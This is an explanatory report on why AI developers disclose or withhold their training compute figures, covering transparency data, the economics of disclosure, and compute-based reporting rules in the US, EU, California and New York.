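Epoch AI's database covers many more developers than the Index. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* presents the database's 1,102 notable models as of late November 2026. A model counts as notable if it improved on the state of the art, was cited many times, had more than a million monthly users, cost over $1 million to train, or was historically significant.

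About half of these models, roughly 550, have no compute figure. Most of the others have only an estimate by Epoch AI, and few have a figure reported by the developer. Disclosure is worse for leading models. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) of Our World in Data shows that none of the models on a timeline of leading systems has a company-reported figure, and almost all of those from the past year lack even an estimate.

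Epoch AI labels a figure "reported" only if the developer stated the total. A figure counts as an estimate if Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying the developer's published parameter and token counts, or guessed it from the model's benchmark scores. The rarity of reported figures therefore makes developers look more secretive than they are, since some have published everything a reader needs for the calculation. Epoch AI expects its most confident estimates to be right to within a factor of three, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability.

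The missing half is also an imperfect measure of secrecy, because the database goes back to 1950 and researchers who wrote older academic papers may have had no reason to record their compute. Developers of recent leading models do know their totals. When Epoch AI cannot estimate one of these, the developer has usually withheld the model's size and training data as well.

Some companies release partial information. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, without giving a figure for any one of them.

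### What developers say about their chips

Developers who don't disclose their total training compute may still describe their hardware. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for hardware details about the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Software searched each model's description page, code and research paper for signs of the chips used in training, and a language model judged the unclear cases.

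For more than 40% of the models, there was no indication of which chips were used in training. Nvidia was by far the most common manufacturer among the rest, and there were signs of its chips for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in the final count.

The share of developers who openly state their training hardware is probably lower than these results suggest. The software counted any mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence, but a developer might mention CUDA only in the instructions for running the finished model. However, the search could miss statements outside the three sources. Ríos and colleagues note that some Chinese developers disclose their chips only in Chinese-language announcements.

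The type of chip also gives only the peak speed in the hardware formula, which is not enough to calculate total training compute. The Hugging Face results therefore overstate compute disclosure, even among developers whose models anyone can download.

Hardware information is even scarcer for closed models. Epoch AI lists training chips for only 38% of the notable closed models in its dataset, and not all of that information came from the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, according to public reports, but neither says which chips it used to train each model.

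### Open and closed developers

Developers that release their models' weights disclose more on average. In the 2025 Index, the five open-weight developers averaged 50 points, while the eight closed developers averaged 35. IBM and Writer each disclosed so much that they distort the averages for compute. Without them, the remaining four open-weight developers averaged 2.25 of the nine compute points, and the seven closed developers averaged 0.4.

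The difference is larger in practice because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also disclosed the size of their training data. Readers can use the two numbers to roughly estimate pre-training compute, although Alibaba earned only one compute point and none of the three companies earned the point for stating total compute.

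If we add these three to IBM and Writer, five of the 13 companies gave either a total or enough information to estimate one roughly. However, the calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, a serious gap for a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1. It also assumes that the developer counted repeated text each time the model processed it.

Developers that release a model's weights may still withhold other information about it. AI21 Labs published Jamba's weights but not the size of its training data, which it had disclosed for its previous model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the best-known open-weight developers in the Index, all ranked in the bottom half.

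### Chinese and American developers

The two Chinese companies averaged 29 points in total, compared with 43 for the nine American ones, or 36.5 without IBM. Most of this gap concerns how people use the models after release. On compute, the averages are almost equal, at 2.5 for the Chinese companies and 2.6 for the American ones. IBM and Writer earned 18 of the American companies' 23 compute points, and the other seven averaged 0.7.

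DeepSeek earned four points for compute disclosure, more than any American company except IBM and Writer. Alibaba earned one, close to the average for the other seven American companies. Nationality may have little to do with DeepSeek's score, since both Chinese companies release their weights, as does Meta, which earned two points. Two companies are also too few to represent a country. The researchers contacted three other Chinese developers, but 01.AI and Baidu declined to take part and Zhipu AI did not reply.

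Chinese developers may be more guarded about their use of domestic chips. Press reports say that DeepSeek has trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Ríos and colleagues found no mention of this in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports. Among well-known developers, they found Ascend chips mentioned only in Zhipu AI's training documentation.

### Did disclosure fall everywhere?

Disclosure fell most clearly among developers of the largest models. OpenAI and Meta used to publish total training compute for their largest models, then stopped. Wan and colleagues also found that the companies that disclosed the least about compute were those whose models had probably used the most, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

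The pattern is less consistent among smaller developers. IBM and Writer now disclose more than they did in 2024, and Thomson Reuters published its stage-by-stage calculation for Thomson in 2026. But AI21 Labs withdrew its figure. Its earlier model had used only 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP, a small fraction of what the largest models used at the time. Mistral, also relatively small, scored zero in 2025 on all 34 indicators about the resources behind its model.

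Disclosure at the frontier has risen and fallen since 2023, when the first edition of the Index found that all ten companies it covered disclosed little about their computational costs. Several companies revealed more in 2024, but most of the industry was secretive again by 2025.

The lack of a standard method cannot fully explain this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which published its method for measuring training compute in 2024. A year later, the five companies together earned four of the 45 available compute points. Google told the Index's researchers that it endorsed the Forum's method but would not publish its compute figure.

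## Why do developers publish the figure or withhold it?

Ritchie points out that developers that keep their training compute secret still need to know it for regulatory reporting, so they could publish their totals within a day. They withhold the number because they worry about how other people might use it. Companies have stated some of their reasons, and outsiders have inferred others from what companies do.

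### OpenAI's reasons for secrecy about GPT-4

The best-known example of withholding is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which omits training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." OpenAI acknowledged the scientific value of transparency and said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh that value against the risks.

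Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023) of *Fortune* that the secrecy was mainly meant to keep rivals from copying the model quickly. In an interview reported by Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, he called safety "not yet as salient a reason" but expected this to change as models became more capable of causing harm.

The safety argument for withholding information is stronger for training methods than for total compute. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous model would learn a lot from OpenAI's code or data, but a FLOP total would show them only roughly how much computing power they needed.

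OpenAI also found a way to publish research about compute without revealing the amount. It predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, some of which used ten thousand times less compute, by fitting this curve:

L(C) = a · C^b + c

The GPT-4 Technical Report uses the equation L = aC^b + c, where L is a model's error, C is its training compute, and a, b and c are constants. On its graphs, OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and showed the smaller models as fractions of it. Readers can still see how steeply error falls as compute grows, because changing the unit of compute affects a but not b. They cannot tell how many FLOP any of the models used.

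OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, stating that its training took 2.1 million H100-hours. The company probably had less to protect because rivals could study the model itself, but this is an inference.

### Other reasons to withhold

Outsiders also see competition as the main motive. Tech Brew (2025) quotes Robusto, an advocate who sees "a large competitive advantage to be gained from secrecy" and thinks rivals might reverse-engineer a company's work from the details it publishes.

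Governments may have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal to open nearly all AI research to everyone. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, likes the idea but accepts that it would essentially wipe out companies' very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the United States' lead over China. Publishing a FLOP total would reveal far less, although Chinese developers would read it too.

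Developers' voluntary promises of openness let them withhold information for commercial or security reasons. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage the risks of their models. According to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), they made an exception for disclosures that "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. Because the promises are voluntary, each company can largely decide when the exception applies.

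Developers may withhold the figure to limit their legal exposure, though this motive is inferred. Vincent reports that some people suspected OpenAI of hiding details of GPT-4 to avoid copyright claims over its training data. When he asked Sutskever about this, Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withholds it for much the same reason it withholds the number of parameters. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion. But compute would be weak evidence in a copyright case because, together with the model's size, it shows roughly how many tokens the developer used but not where the text came from.

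A developer may also withhold its figure to avoid attention from regulators. If it publishes a total above a rule's compute threshold, it effectively admits that the rule applies, and if the total is just below the threshold, regulators may ask what it left out. This motive is also inferred, and it is weaker where the developer must give the regulator its figure anyway.

### Reasons to publish

Scientists need compute figures to repeat one another's work and to compare training methods fairly, since a method may look better only because its inventors used more compute. OpenAI's table for GPT-3 served this purpose. Sutskever defended the secrecy about GPT-4 but agreed that people would learn more about models if more researchers could study them.

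Companies also publish compute figures as advertising. When Inflection and Meta announced their totals in 2023 and 2024, a large total was a sign that a company had the resources to compete with OpenAI, although neither company's motive is certain. More recently, developers have advertised how little compute they need. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the start-up Magic, describes matching the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic puts its total at about half of GPT-3's, which would be roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the cost at about $500,000. Magic says that because it doesn't have 100,000 chips, it can compete with large companies only through better algorithms.

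A developer can advertise its efficiency without disclosing its total training compute. Meta states in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it can match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It estimated this ratio by training a series of small models with its new methods and extrapolating from the results. The ratio describes the methods, so it doesn't show how much compute Meta used for Muse Spark itself, which could be more than it used for Maverick.

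Environmental reporting is another reason to publish, because the energy a training run uses depends largely on its compute. According to Wan and colleagues, AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and a total of 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP. A rival could use the resulting ratio, about 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, to estimate the compute of any developer that had similar chips and published its energy use, so a company that wants to hide either figure has to withhold both. Kahn reports that OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's carbon footprint.

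Some customers may value openness. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, were considerably more transparent than those selling to consumers. Business customers may ask for more documentation before they buy, but the Index cannot show whether this explains the difference.

Developers may also publish information to influence regulation. A company that trains capable models with little compute has a reason to say so if it wants lawmakers to rely less on compute thresholds. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP could serve this purpose, whether or not the company intended it to.

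### What would the public learn?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recently said that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recently wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argue that the companies could start by publishing their training compute, because the figures would help people understand what is driving AI progress.

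AI progress can come from more compute or from better methods, which the paper calls know-how. Compute has physical and political limits. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, power plants and grid connections take years to build, and governments can restrict chip exports. Know-how doesn't face the same limits, so if it drives most progress, AI could keep improving quickly and leave governments little time to react. The paper compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when growth from longer working hours had an obvious limit but growth from better machines did not.

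A compute figure would help show how much of a model's improvement came from better methods rather than more compute. Suppose that matching this year's best model with last year's methods would have taken 15 times the compute its developer used last year. If the developer used five times as much compute as last year, better methods supplied the remaining factor of three, but if it used only 1.5 times as much, they supplied a factor of ten. Outsiders could barely tell these cases apart even with Epoch AI's most confident estimates, which are usually right to within a factor of three.

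However, know-how depends partly on compute, because researchers discover better methods by running experiments. In 2024, experiments took up most of OpenAI's research and training compute. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the growth of know-how too. A figure for the final training run alone would leave out those experiments and so understate the importance of compute.

One reader of Ritchie's newsletter objected that companies count FLOP in different ways, so their figures would be inconsistent. This is a serious problem for comparisons between companies, since counting rules can change a total several-fold. It matters less for tracking one company's progress over time, if the company keeps the same rules.

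### What could a rival infer from one total?

A closed model's total training compute does not by itself reveal the model's size or how much data it was trained on. If a developer announces that it used 10^26 FLOP, rivals can calculate from the standard formula only that the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens is about 1.7 × 10^25. The model could have 200 billion active parameters and 83 trillion training tokens, or a trillion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Rivals might narrow this down by guessing the model's size from its speed and price.

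Competitors can look up the parameter count of an open-weight model, so a published compute figure lets them estimate how much data it was trained on. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token. At 40% utilisation, its 2.1 million H100-hours of training would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip's 16-bit speed, or twice that at its 8-bit speed. If OpenAI spent nearly all those hours on pre-training, the model processed roughly 100 or 200 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Meta used only 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 80 times as many active parameters. A competitor could infer that OpenAI thought it worthwhile to train a model with so few active parameters on far more data.

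A published total can also reveal how efficient a developer's methods are. A rival can use its own scaling law to work out how much compute it would need for an equally capable model. If the rival would need 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer used 10^26, the developer's methods are about five times as efficient. The rival wouldn't know what those methods are, but it would know that better ones exist and might spend more on looking for them.

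This comparison is imprecise, partly because the result depends on the test. Magic estimated that its methods were 45 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro's when it tested the models on research papers, and 127 times as efficient on mathematics problems. Magic could also test DeepSeek's model as it was before post-training, but developers of closed models such as Claude and Gemini don't release those versions. A rival would have to compare the finished models, whose scores also depend on post-training.

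Rivals already have other information about one another's resources. For instance, OpenAI has disclosed the total electric power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI used to estimate the company's stock of chips. A training total would reveal something about how the company uses those chips, which is harder to see from outside.

Publishing total training compute does the most competitive harm to a developer that is much more efficient than its rivals realise. A developer of about average efficiency would give away little of value by publishing that one total.

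### Would delay, rounding or ranges help?

Publishing the figure a year late would protect most of what rivals want to know. The compute used for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so the figure would describe a run about a fifth as large as the latest ones. Rivals may also have found similar methods by then. Researchers could still use the figures to study what had driven progress, though they would notice a sudden change a year late. A regulator that wants to require precautions during training would need the figure sooner.

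Reporting a rounded figure or a range hides small advantages better than large ones. If developers reported their totals only in bands, with the top of each band three times the bottom, rivals could not detect a 20% improvement in efficiency but would still notice a tenfold one. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models gives only an upper limit, but competitors can learn from it that a developer can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. That may be more useful to them than an exact figure for any one model.

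The bands would be precise enough to show long-term trends. An estimate of the growth in compute between two models could be wrong by up to a factor of three, which is too much for comparing models released a year apart. But compute grows about 3,000-fold over five years, so an error of that size would make little difference. If the edges of the bands matched the legal thresholds, readers could also see which side of a threshold each model was on.

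### Why doesn't silence count against a company?

Most companies would have a reason to disclose information if customers and investors assumed the worst about those that stayed silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this effect in separate papers in 1981. In a simple example, companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and customers pay each company according to the quality they expect. Companies can stay silent but cannot lie.

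If every firm is silent, customers expect the average quality, 0.5. Firms above 0.5 can then earn more by disclosing their quality. Once they do, the average among the silent firms is only 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until even poor firms disclose to distinguish themselves from worse ones.

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia showed how a cost of disclosure can stop the process. If disclosure costs c, a firm of quality q receives q − c when it discloses. Suppose that all firms below some cut-off t stay silent. Customers expect such firms to have an average quality of t/2, so that is what a silent firm receives. A firm exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

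t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If disclosure costs 0.1, the bottom 20% of firms stay silent. At 0.4, the bottom 80% do, and from 0.5 upwards no firm gains by disclosing. Customers judge a silent firm less harshly than they would if disclosure were free, because they know it might be good but have found disclosure too expensive.

The main cost of disclosure for an AI developer is the advantage it gives rivals, and Anthropic has described sharing its numbers as costly. Even a small cost can deter disclosure if few people care about the figure. If only a quarter of customers take it into account, the benefit of disclosure falls to a quarter, the cut-off rises to 8c, and a cost of 0.1 leads 80% of firms to withhold the figure instead of 20%. This may be close to reality, because customers can try a model themselves and have little need to know how much compute went into it. Wan and colleagues suggest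 that the largest companies want to avoid very low transparency scores but have little incentive to earn high ones.

The model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good, and this assumption fits AI developers badly. A high compute total shows that a developer has money and chips, and suggests that its AI model is capable. But once people have tested the AI model, a high total may suggest that the developer needed more compute than its rivals to achieve the same result. Regulators may also see a high total as a reason for closer scrutiny. So when a developer withholds the figure, its audience can't tell whether the figure is embarrassingly high or low.

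Disclosure also harms some developers more than others. If quality means efficiency, the best firms have the most valuable secrets. Suppose each firm would lose a fixed share of its quality by disclosing, instead of a fixed amount. If the share is 60%, the best firm would receive only 0.4 by disclosing, less than the 0.5 it receives when everyone is silent, so no firm would want to go first. If the share is 40%, the best firm would receive 0.6, so it would disclose and start the unravelling. In this version of the model, a modest increase in competition could move an industry from full disclosure to none.

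The theory also assumes that disclosures are truthful, but outsiders cannot easily check a compute figure. It still helps explain why IBM and Writer publish their figures. They probably lose little by doing so, and their customers may care about the figures more than most customers do.

### Why a common rule might succeed

If only one company publishes its training compute, it has a disadvantage that it would not have if everyone published. Suppose two equally efficient developers would each gain 1 point in public trust by disclosing, but would also lose 3 points of competitive advantage to the other. If only one discloses, it ends up 2 points worse off and its rival 3 points better off. If both disclose, the competitive effects cancel out and each ends up 1 point better off. But each developer does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so neither discloses unless something binds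 both to do so.

A common rule could also require every developer to count compute in the same way. Withholding the figure would break the rule, so people would no longer have to guess why a company had done it. Rivals could help enforce the rule. Cotra argues that researchers at competing companies have perhaps the best expertise and incentives to notice when a developer breaks a rule.

Under a rule requiring developers to publish their training compute, a developer with a large lead in efficiency would reveal more than it learned from others, so it would have a reason to oppose the rule. Developers in countries without such a rule could read the published figures and keep their own secret.

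A rule also needs enforcement, as the EU's experience with training data shows. From August 2025, the AI Act required developers of new general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but the Commission could not enforce the requirement until a year later. During that year, developers held back. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* attributes this to each developer waiting for another to publish the first complete summary. According to Tech Policy Press, some published only a paragraph or two, far less than the law required.

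## What must developers report to governments?

The European Union requires AI developers to record how much compute they used to train a model and to give the figure to a regulator on request. California and New York use training compute to decide which developers their AI safety laws cover, but neither state requires developers to report it. For about a year, the US federal government required reports on the largest training runs, until President Trump revoked the executive order that mandated them.

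| | US order of 2023, with 2024 proposal | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who reports | Developers above the threshold and owners of very large clusters | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers above the threshold, with more duties for large companies | Large developers above the threshold |
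| Compute figure | Capacity of each cluster | Total training compute | None | None |
| When | Every quarter | Notification within two weeks, full details on request | When releasing a model | When releasing a model |
| To whom | Commerce Department | European Commission | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the Department of Financial Services |
| Public? | No | Only a list of models | Partly | Partly |
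| Power to check | Subpoenas and inspections | Demands for documents and access to the model | Attorney General can sue | Attorney General can sue |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### The US executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That was almost five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the order mostly concerned models that companies had yet to build. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act,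 a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from businesses for national defence.

The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. About 100,000 H100 chips reach that speed in 16-bit format, and at 40% utilisation they would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Officials could have compared these reports with what developers said about their training runs. But a cluster of 50,000 chips could complete the same run in two months, and its owner would not have had to report it.

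The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting rules in September 2024. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its first report, a company would have to report for another seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to declare. The bureau expected the rules to affect at most 15 companies.

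The proposal listed the subjects of these questions, including training activities, security and safety tests. An exact FLOP total was not on the list, so the bureau would have had to ask for it separately. The Defense Production Act lets officials check the answers by issuing subpoenas, inspecting records and taking sworn testimony. It also keeps confidential business information out of public view. The maximum penalty for deliberate violations is a $10,000 fine, which is trivial for a large company, and a year in prison, which is a serious risk for an executive.

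The bureau had not finalized the rules when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration has since relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to frontier models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). Officials can use early access to test what a model can do, but not to find out how much compute the developer used.

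### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers normally know this in advance, so a company that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP should notify the Commission around the start of training, which may be months before release.

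The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer can argue at the same time that the model does not pose systemic risks despite its compute, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Commission can also designate models below the threshold because of their capabilities. A developer that keeps its total just under 10^25 FLOP could therefore still face the stricter rules.

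Developers record the full compute figure in the technical documentation, which the Act requires even for most general-purpose models below the threshold. The documentation must state the computational resources used in training, such as the number of FLOP, along with the training time and energy consumption. Developers keep it up to date and hand it over only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. They must also give some documentation to companies that build products on their models, but this version need not include compute.

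Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk. If an open-source developer calculates a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, it does not have to keep the records that would show whether it counted correctly. The Commission can still ask for information it needs to assess compliance, but it would first need a reason to suspect that the total was wrong.

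The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard form for documenting the compute total and how it was calculated. Signatories promise to keep each version for ten years after they release the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still requires Meta and xAI to document their compute, but they can use a different format.

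These obligations began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to test a model, and order a developer to withdraw it from the market. Its power to demand documents is the most useful for checking compute, because tests of a finished model do not show how many operations its training used.

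A developer that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to such a demand can receive the maximum fine, even if it has otherwise complied with the Act. At 3% of worldwide turnover, that would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

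The threshold has stayed the same. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay deadlines for high-risk uses of AI, but left the 10^25 figure unchanged. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

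### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the European one (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The definition does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 4 × 10^25 to generate private training data. Its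 total would be 1.2 × 10^26 in Europe, but it could argue that its model was below California's threshold.

California is also more lenient than the EU toward companies that modify other developers' models. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself to train the model. It therefore needs to know only its own compute figure, whereas the EU's one-third test also requires the original developer's.

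All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The report includes basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. None of these documents has to state the model's training compute.

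A published report might suggest that a model used more than 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't confirm this, because companies can voluntarily publish similar reports for smaller models.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to the law's text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, both these summaries and reports of serious safety incidents are exempt from public records requests. They cover risks and accidents, so they do not have to include a compute figure either.

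California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The law doesn't require a compute figure, so a developer that miscounted its training compute would break the law only if it failed to meet a requirement, such as publishing a transparency report.

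*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the California approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. For compute, the law relies mostly on trust, since the developer determines whether its model is above 10^26 operations and no agency routinely sees the calculation. An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed.

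New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' laws use training compute to define which models they cover, but neither requires developers to report how much they used.

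### California's review of its threshold

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026 but has not yet published its conclusions. The state's record of the assignment, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August.

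The law requires the department to consider similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested parties, and how simple it is to determine whether a model or company is covered. The department should also favour definitions that let developers know early whether the law will apply to them, and that others can verify.

The 10^26 threshold is good for early notice but hard for outsiders to verify, since most leading developers keep their totals secret and SB 53 does not require them to publish. The department could make verification easier by recommending that developers report a figure and explain how they calculated it. A revenue threshold would be easier to check, since companies already have audited accounts, but it would provide little information about any particular model.

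The department must also consider whether the definition still covers models at the frontier. Anthropic put most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP. If it counted compute as California does, SB 53 did not require transparency reports for those models, even the ones at the frontier. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer if it had trained a larger model, but the law requires these reports only for models above that threshold.

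The department can recommend a lower threshold, but only the legislature can adopt it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Lawmakers replaced this power with the department's annual report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

California published separate recommendations on AI safety in November 2026. They call for mandatory safety standards and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California. The state has also passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. These could eventually give the state people qualified to check a compute figure, but those people would still need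 a right to see the developer's records.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their frontier models. An evaluator that found a risk of catastrophic harm would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model's release, but only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

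The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, objected to this threshold. He said in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

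Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that large companies could absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than smaller firms and independent developers, so the rules could give established companies an advantage. According to the same article, leading models are trained with about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

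Falling prices support his prediction about start-ups. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the 10^25 FLOP training run that Heim and Koessler priced at $7 million in 2024 now costs about $3 million, and it would cost well under $1 million by the end of 2030. A compliance cost of $1 million a year would be a serious burden for a start-up with a $3 million training budget but hardly noticeable for OpenAI.

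The figure of 10^27 describes only the largest models. It fits Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models suggests that other leading models use less than a tenth as much. The best answer to the proposal's critics is that if Congress set the threshold at 10^26, it would miss some of the most capable models on the market, and at 10^27 it would miss nearly all of them.

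The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition imposes unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models. This is hard to avoid with a definition based on compute alone, because a start-up's ordinary model and a large company's most efficient one may have used the same amount. Lawmakers can separate them by adding a company-size test, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold. Congress could then set a low compute threshold without placing the main costs on small firms. A size test would help a fast-growing start-up less, and it would exempt a small company that built a dangerous model.

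A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Its backers have not formally introduced it, and a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If it passed as drafted, it could suspend much of what California and New York require.

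*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has also released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor for AI legislation. A floor normally lets states impose stricter rules, so the two approaches would have very different effects on any state that wanted to require compute reports.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose to the government how they use AI to build AI, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These disclosures could help explain why a model is more capable than its training compute would suggest.

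### California's proposal for compute allocation reports

A California bill introduced in December 2026, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), would go further than SB 53 by requiring companies to publish figures about their compute. Very large developers would have to report each month how they divide their computing capacity among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

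The bill would also limit the share of compute that these developers may use for frontier AI research and development, including training. It would apply to companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year. The spending test addresses much of Sacks's objection, since few start-ups spend close to that much.

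Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of SB 27's sponsors, support the bill but think developers could manipulate the figures they report (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The bill would measure compute in operations and let each developer choose its method. Suppose a company has two equal groups of chips. One does research in 16-bit format, and the other serves customers in 8-bit format, which runs about twice as fast. At the same utilisation, research uses half the chips but accounts for only a third of the operations.

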